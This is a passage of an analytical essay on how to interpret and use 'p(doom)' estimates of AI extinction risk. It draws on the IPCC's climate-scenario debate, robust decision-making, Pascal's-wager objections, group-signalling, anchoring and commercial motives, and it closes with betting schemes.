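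Wigley and Raper made the projections much more informative, but they acknowledged that their equal weighting of the scenarios needed further study. Under equal weighting, the probability of a future depends on how many scenarios of that kind the modellers happened to write. If five of 35 scenarios involve heavy use of coal, that future gets a 1 in 7 chance. Adding five more versions of it would raise the chance to 1 in 4 without any new evidence about coal use.

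In 2002, the scenario authors defended their decision not to assign probabilities. According to the IPCC, the lead authors unanimously believed that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was well enough accepted to pass its review. They especially doubted predictions of social and economic trends after 2050. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, added that people change their behaviour in response to forecasts, which makes that behaviour largely impossible to predict. They recommended using scenarios for human choices and conditional probabilities for what follows from those choices.

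Each side thought the other's approach would let politics influence decisions. Schneider and his allies feared that decision-makers would assign the probabilities themselves, without the techniques experts use to control their biases, as the IPCC (2007) reports. Their opponents feared that decision-makers would believe whichever experts' probabilities suited their existing values. Both fears seem reasonable, and they also apply to p(doom).

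By 2007 researchers were increasingly publishing probabilities for climate sensitivity, the amount the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles. They had temperature records and physical models to guide these estimates, but they continued to disagree about emissions. Preston (2014) described a "cottage industry" of studies that estimated the probabilities of climate impacts despite many warnings against doing so. Specialists in deep uncertainty were still objecting in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), which argued that planners should look for responses that many scenarios have in common instead of demanding agreement on one set of probabilities.

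The precedent gives some support to both sides of the AI dispute. Scientists agreed more easily on probabilities for the physical part of the problem than for the human part, and nearly all of the risk from AI depends on people's decisions and on technology that doesn't exist yet. But readers assumed probabilities when none were given, and a hurried reader may likewise give each of the four AI scenarios in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* a 25% chance.

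### Policies that work across a range

Nakicenovic later worked with the decision researcher Robert Lempert and others on *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (2004), which proposes a way to make decisions without first agreeing on probabilities. They call the usual method "predict-then-act". Experts estimate how likely each future is, and then an analyst works out which policy has the best expected result. This works well for many problems, but they argue that it can fail under deep uncertainty, when people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely the possibilities are, or how to value the results.

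Their alternative starts with the policies. Analysts use a computer to generate many plausible futures and test each policy in all of them. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in almost every future, identify the futures in which it fails, and search for cheap ways to protect against those. They consider probabilities only after these steps. In one study of climate policy, the analysts worked out how likely severe damage and high climate variability would have to be before a government should abandon the most robust strategy for another. The government then had to judge only whether the odds were above or below that level.

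A simplified example of how this could work for AI compares the $10 billion programme with a long halt to AI development that would cost $40 trillion and halve the risk of extinction. Each cell gives the expected benefit minus the cost, using the same value for the loss as before.

| Policy | Risk is 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk is 1 in 1,000 | Risk is 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion programme | −$9.2 billion | +$790 billion | +$80 trillion |
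| $40 trillion halt | −$40 trillion | −$36 trillion | +$360 trillion |

The programme is fairly robust because it does very well in two cases and loses relatively little money in the other. The halt is the best policy if the risk is 1 in 10 and a terrible one otherwise. A government might therefore start with the programme and prepare for a halt, while watching for evidence that would justify one. Lempert and colleagues describe climate strategies of this kind, which combine an initial rate of emissions cuts with signs that would show when to change it.

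This approach doesn't remove personal judgement. Lempert and colleagues admit that analysts choose which models, futures and policies to consider, and that their method is in many respects more subjective than predict-then-act. If an analyst left out the column for a risk of 1 in 10, nobody would consider a halt, and adding a column for a risk of 1 in a billion would make the programme look slightly worse. Analysts need at least a rough sense of probability to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

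Lempert and colleagues also say that predict-then-act is probably better when few options protect against several dangers at once. That may seriously limit the use of robust strategies for AI. Waiting for evidence is robust only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it. A government can raise a sea wall later if the sea rises faster than expected, but it could not choose the halt later if AI systems had taken control permanently.

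### Very large stakes and very small probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to expected-value reasoning itself when the stakes are this large. Some people give extinction an almost unlimited negative value because it would prevent all future lives. This seems to imply that reducing existential risk should always be everyone's top priority, however small the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal happiness outweighs any earthly sacrifice.

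The comparison fits some arguments very well. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, quotes a blogger who gives a 0.01% chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. The expected number is then 10⁴⁸, so lowering the risk of extinction by 1 in 10²⁰ would be worth 10²⁸ lives. On this reasoning, a project with almost no chance of success would be better than saving everyone alive today.

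Thorstad answers with a version of an old objection to Pascal's wager, that there might instead be a god who punishes believers. Someone could equally well imagine that humanity's survival will lead to a dictator who tortures everyone for a very long time. Anyone can keep inventing such futures, so people have to argue about which are more plausible. Thorstad also points out that most detailed claims about the distant future must have tiny probabilities, because they contradict one another.

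The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises in the same essay, replied in a comment that he found the torture scenarios far less credible than the hopeful ones. He had used a 1% chance only to illustrate how expected value works. If there is a 1% chance that the stakes are enormous, he argues, they are enormous in expectation, so a critic can't dismiss them by showing that the hopeful scenario is probably false. This argument holds if the probability is 1%, but Thorstad doubts that it is anywhere near that figure.

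Other philosophers reply that the probabilities in the case for reducing existential risk aren't tiny. In a passage Thorstad quotes, Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill note that cycling 35 miles carries about a 1 in a million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. They think it plausible to assign at least a 1 in 100,000 chance to $1 billion of well-chosen spending preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill eight billion people, the spending would save at least 80,000 lives in expectation, at most $12,500 each, even without counting anyone not yet born.

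Some thinkers would ignore very small probabilities, but their cut-offs vary. The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century mathematician, suggested about 1 in 100,000, and the 20th-century mathematician Émile Borel suggested 1 in a million. The philosopher Bradley Monton uses 5 in 10¹⁶. Greaves and MacAskill's estimate just reaches Condorcet's cut-off and is well above the other two. Thorstad replies that the chance falls much lower when an argument also depends on several bold claims, such as that existential risk is now 10–20% a century and will soon drop by a factor of at least 10,000 and stay that low for a million years. This is a strong objection to arguments about the distant future, but a much weaker one to an argument about people alive now.

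Greaves and MacAskill's reply shows that the probabilities may be large enough to matter. But Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute whether the probabilities are well founded, and the reply doesn't show that they are. An unfounded estimate of 3% could mislead a government more than an unfounded estimate of one in a trillion, because officials are more likely to act on the higher figure.

### When the exact figure doesn't matter

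If every credible estimate is high enough to justify an action, a government can take the action without deciding which estimate is right. Schneider (2003) made an argument of this kind in testimony to a US Senate committee. He took 3.5°C of warming as the point at which climate change becomes dangerous, and combined two IPCC emissions scenarios with low, middle and high values for climate sensitivity. In the scenario with heavy use of fossil fuels, even the middle value led to more than 3.5°C of warming before 2100. In the scenario with rapid progress in clean technology, the high value still led to that much warming, and there was a 10% chance that the true sensitivity was even higher.

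Schneider gave neither scenario a probability, although two years earlier he had complained that the IPCC had not assigned probabilities to scenarios. He concluded that in studies like this one, the chance of passing a dangerous threshold was typically "tens of percent", and that society would have to weigh it against the cost of reducing emissions. He still expected researchers to estimate the scenarios' probabilities, but thought their estimates would remain controversial for a long time.

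For AI, whether the exact figure matters depends on the policy. The $10 billion programme is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 in 80,000. Dean Ball and James Fodor are both well known for thinking the risk is low, yet Ball's improvised estimate of 0.01% is eight times that threshold and Fodor's 0.05% is 40 times. If no credible estimate is lower than theirs, a government can fund the programme without deciding whether the risk is 0.05% or 50%. But the halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1%. The superforecasters' median is below 1% and the AI experts' median is above it, so a government would have to decide whom to believe.

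Even for cheap measures, someone has to decide which estimates are credible. Marc Andreessen's 0% is below any threshold, and the college graduates' 1 in 30 million is below the threshold for this programme. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even the superforecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk. The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the programme would cut the risk by only a thousandth, it is worthwhile only if the risk is above 1 in 800, or 0.125%, and Ball and Fodor could then consistently oppose it. The government would then learn more from studying whether the programme works than from asking more people for their p(doom).

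## Estimates as signals of group membership

Listeners can learn something about a speaker from a p(doom) even if they learn nothing about AI. They will probably take someone who says 90% for a "doomer", a mocking name for people who expect AI to end in disaster, and someone who says 0% for an "accelerationist", who wants the technology to advance as fast as possible. Such a number is a good way to signal membership of a group because stating it takes no effort and nobody can prove it wrong for years. A forecast of next month's inflation would work poorly, since anyone who chose it for effect would soon be proved wrong.

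Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who work on AI safety now quote a high p(doom) partly to show that they belong to the group and take its mission seriously. They offer this as an impression and give no examples.

King, who wants to reduce the risk, calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a person belongs to. In his account, worried people celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, and their opponents respond by calling them "doomers". Once people think of doomers as a single group, they can dismiss all of them as soon as one makes a bad argument. Part of King's evidence is a post he could not find again, which said that effective altruists now exclude people with a low p(doom) from their "cuddle pile". He describes his essay as complete speculation, informed by arguments on Twitter.

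In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the distant future have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge. On this view, forecasting both informs the community and helps hold it together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the study as finding that close networks and shared jargon give the community influence, but that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation and may come to think alike.

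An estimate can signal group membership and still be sincere. Someone can honestly believe the risk is 20% and, by saying so, also reveal which books they have read. Ahmed said in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest". Many seemed to want a place to discuss these ideas without stigma.

### Low numbers and refusals

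A low number can also signal group membership. Marc Andreessen's 0% is hard to read as a careful estimate, because no evidence could rule out disaster completely. Dean Ball improvised his 0.01% because he thought the concept was unserious, so he was partly expressing his opinion of the question.

Refusing to give a probability can also show which side someone is on. King describes accelerationists who dismiss every p(doom) as made up, although they presumably accept probabilities in everyday life. But Neel Nanda once refused because he was not confident in his answer, and a listener who heard only the refusal could not have known why.

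Other signs of membership are just as hard to read. Ahmed met people who wore effective altruism merchandise but told her that they just liked the community and didn't identify as effective altruists. A number signals membership only if the speaker and the audience interpret it the same way. Lina Khan offered 15% as a sign of optimism, which bewildered the experts.

### Selection and conformity

Self-selection can make a group's estimates unusually high even if no member is trying to impress others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and someone who thinks a technology is that powerful may reasonably fear it. They also suspect that people with a high p(doom) are more inclined to take up forecasting.

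Suppose a tenth of computer science students put the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 0.1%. If the worried students are ten times as likely to go into AI safety, they make up 53% of the recruits. The median estimate is then 0.1% among students and 20% among recruits, although nobody has changed their mind.

Conformity would produce the same difference by changing people's estimates after they join. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking people for their estimates before they enter the field and again a few years later. Nobody seems to have published such a study, so the evidence is indirect.

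Most of the evidence counts against strong conformity. Few people changed their minds during the 2022 tournament, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasts mainly reflect beliefs people already held. The AI experts also remained divided. A quarter of them put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.25% or less and a quarter at 12% or more, even though the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which interviewed 17 AI safety experts, found more opposition to the field's standard views than expected.

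The evidence that estimates reflect group membership is mainly anecdotal. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments but "walk away regardless believing the conclusions". According to Shendruk, specialists in existential risk gave the highest median probability of extinction by AI in the 2022 tournament, 4.75%. Conformity, selection or greater knowledge of the subject could explain that result.

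Selection can also lower a group's estimates. When worried employees leave an AI company, the average estimate among those who stay goes down. In most fields, results would eventually expose a bias in either direction. Narayanan and Kapoor note that if a community of election forecasters favoured incumbents, a few elections would reveal the mistake. Forecasters of extinction have no such series of results to correct them.

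Surveys have a further selection problem because people choose whether to reply. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed replied, and 77% of those agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The share among everyone emailed could range from 8%, if all the non-respondents disagreed, to 98%, if they all agreed. It is surely somewhere between these extremes, but we can't tell where from the replies alone. Katja Grace found that median answers were similar however much respondents had thought about the subject, which is reassuring, but her comparison included only people who had replied. A stronger check would be to pick some non-respondents at random and pay them enough to answer.

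Many outsiders share the fear of AI, so it is not only one community's custom. In a YouGov poll of October 2025, 63% of American adults thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, as SmarterArticles reports. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. These answers don't show that the public has a considered estimate, though. Telling a pollster that AI will probably destroy humanity takes as little effort as posting a p(doom), and 85% of the people in the YouGov poll who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

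### Anchoring on published numbers

People who are unsure of a quantity often start from a number they have seen and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the medians from the 2022 tournament to become anchors. They think the danger of groupthink is greater when forecasters have less evidence. Anchoring would also make agreement between forecasters less impressive, as Max Harms's bean jar showed.

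If anchoring is strong, new estimates should cluster around well-known ones. In the autumn of 2026, Hubinger gave an estimate above 10%, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Nanda gave one of at least 10%. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", according to Harford. The three may have influenced one another, but 10% is also an obvious choice for anyone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but still far too likely to accept.

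Estimates from public figures and surveyed researchers still vary enormously, which suggests that anchoring has limits. An experiment could test this by showing a random half of the participants a published median before asking everyone for their own estimate. The closest existing result is from the 2022 test on college graduates, who saw examples of rare events rather than other people's forecasts.

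### Attention and money

Harford points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides wanting to know the future. Roger Babson, an economic forecaster of the early 20th century, tried to apply Isaac Newton's ideas to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but he built a reputation by heavily advertising his successes. Harford also retells a story about Louis XI of France, who had decided to execute his astrologer and asked the man to predict his own death. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, which saved his life.

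Harford thinks "AI merchants" have captured attention that might otherwise go to nuclear war or pandemics. Shendruk makes a similar complaint about the harm AI is already doing, such as helping scammers impersonate politicians, and cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents. Her figures show that reported harms are rising, but not that people care less about them after hearing about extinction.

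Others suspect that warnings of extinction are a sales technique. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who give these warnings are presenting their work as important enough to demand unprecedented investment. *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) likewise says that predictions of disaster generate press and impress investors. Sceptics can profit from attention too. The news site Zeteo published Marx's essay for paying subscribers, a day after one by Nate Soares that argued the opposite.

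Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes another popular version of the theory, in which companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will let only a few large firms build AI. He thinks all the versions are clearly false. If they were true, we would expect people who work for AI companies to be more alarmed than people who don't, and their warnings to have begun once they had something to sell.

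Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. He also shows that Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Four years later, an adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to prevent an arms race. The adviser recalled that Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept asking how they could raise more money. Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried.

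This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that their employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than other people, because he mostly lists individuals. A direct test would compare the survey answers of academics and company staff. Amodei's early interest also doesn't explain why a company publicises such warnings now, since publicising a sincere belief can still be good for business.

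Serazio, who studies media, describes more than 70 AI commercials in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) and finds that they promise empowerment and efficiency. The companies seem to prefer showing everyday uses, such as organising a book club, to showing catastrophe. Serazio nevertheless thinks warnings about AI's dangers help sell the technology, "intentional or not". Investors may respond to different messages than viewers do. Showing that warnings attract money would require comparing what investors offer with and without them, but in the autumn of 2026 both sides relied mostly on examples.

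### Motives and truth

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of its source. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio replies that the risks can be real even if the warnings are also advertising. Similarly, the claim that cigarettes cause cancer is true even if a tobacco company's rival makes it for selfish reasons.

However, a speaker's motive affects how much a listener should learn from a bare statement. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous. An honest expert would warn of danger 90% of the time if AI is very dangerous and 30% of the time if it isn't. Someone who only wants to show loyalty would give the warning 90% of the time either way. The table uses the rule for revising odds to show how a warning from each should change the listener's estimate.

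| Speaker | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | 3 | 25% |
| Equally likely to be either | 1.5 | 14% |
| Person showing loyalty | 1 | 10% |

If the listener is sure that the speaker is only showing loyalty, the warning should have no effect, and it still gives no reason to go below 10%. The speaker's motives matter a great deal for a figure like Hubinger's, which rests on reputation instead of data, as Shendruk says of experts' estimates in general. They matter much less when the speaker gives an argument, because the listener can examine it without trusting anyone.

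Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI, which makes pure self-interest a less plausible motive. Alexander writes that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions as well. Tenbarge (2026) notes in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for about six weeks, or a few months at most, so his sacrifice may have been smaller. A sacrifice of any size is evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right, since people have given up their possessions because they sincerely and wrongly expected the world to end on a particular date.

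Holding the same belief can also pay well. Ahmed mentions people who might earn $400,000 a year working on safety at Anthropic. But she adds that those who want to halt AI entirely, whom outsiders call doomers, are not particularly well funded. Commercial motives therefore explain this group's views least well.

A commenter on *Stop talking about p(doom)* objected that the belief that AI may well kill everyone is a "1000x stronger" shibboleth than any number, and much easier to mock. Someone who says "we are gambling with our lives", one of the phrases King recommends, also reveals which side they are on. King answered that people react to short phrases more than to ideas. For example, people who talk positively about eugenics are hated, while embryo selection is taken seriously. He may be right about the term "p(doom)", but people can avoid the term and still give a number, as in "a 10%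 chance of extinction".

### Anonymity, published reasoning and bets

If people exaggerate to impress others, their estimates should become less extreme when nobody knows who gave them. No one seems to have published a study comparing the same people's public and anonymous p(doom) estimates. Comparing famous people's estimates with survey medians doesn't answer the question, because journalists often quote people whose views are striking. The anonymous computer scientist whom AI Impacts interviewed gave high figures without being able to gain public credit for them, but this is a single case. Anonymity also doesn't correct for selection or anchoring, and it prevents readers from holding forecasters to account.

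Publishing the reasoning behind an estimate also makes it less of a signal of group membership, because writing a detailed argument takes more effort than copying a number and exposes the writer to criticism from outside the group. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code that would require researchers to document their work and share it publicly, so that outsiders could challenge a close-knit community's claims.

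The reasons may be poor. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations from the 2022 tournament and found the kind of speculation ordinary people engage in. Some forecasters suggested that AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Readers can at least judge these explanations for themselves, which they can't do with a percentage.

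Bets are the usual way to make people pay for exaggerating, but they work badly for extinction because a pessimist who wins will not be alive to collect. The optimist can solve this by paying first, for example by giving the pessimist $1,000 today in return for a promise to repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives.

If safe investments earn 4% a year, someone who sees no risk of extinction breaks even by repaying $1,480. Someone who assigns probability *q* to extinction within ten years breaks even at $1,480/(1 − *q*), because they expect to repay only if humanity survives. The table converts these sums to annual interest rates.

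| Credence in extinction within ten years | Break-even repayment | Annual interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,480 | 4.0% |
| 1% | $1,495 | 4.1% |
| 10% | $1,645 | 5.1% |
| 50% | $2,960 | 11.5% |
| 90% | $14,802 | 30.9% |

The bet barely separates people who disagree about small probabilities. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should be willing to pay only about one percentage point more in interest than someone who puts it at zero, and many people borrow at higher rates for reasons unrelated to AI. The optimist also has to trust that the pessimist will have the money in ten years, though someone who expects the world to end has less reason to save. People who already have enough to spend may gain little from an extra $1,000 now, however worried they are.

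A bet can also signal group membership. Someone who announces a $100 wager to thousands of followers may value the attention more than the money. Larger bets on events that both sides expect to survive, such as a serious AI-caused accident by 2031, would make it more expensive to exaggerate the risk of those events, but people could still exaggerate the risk of extinction without losing money.
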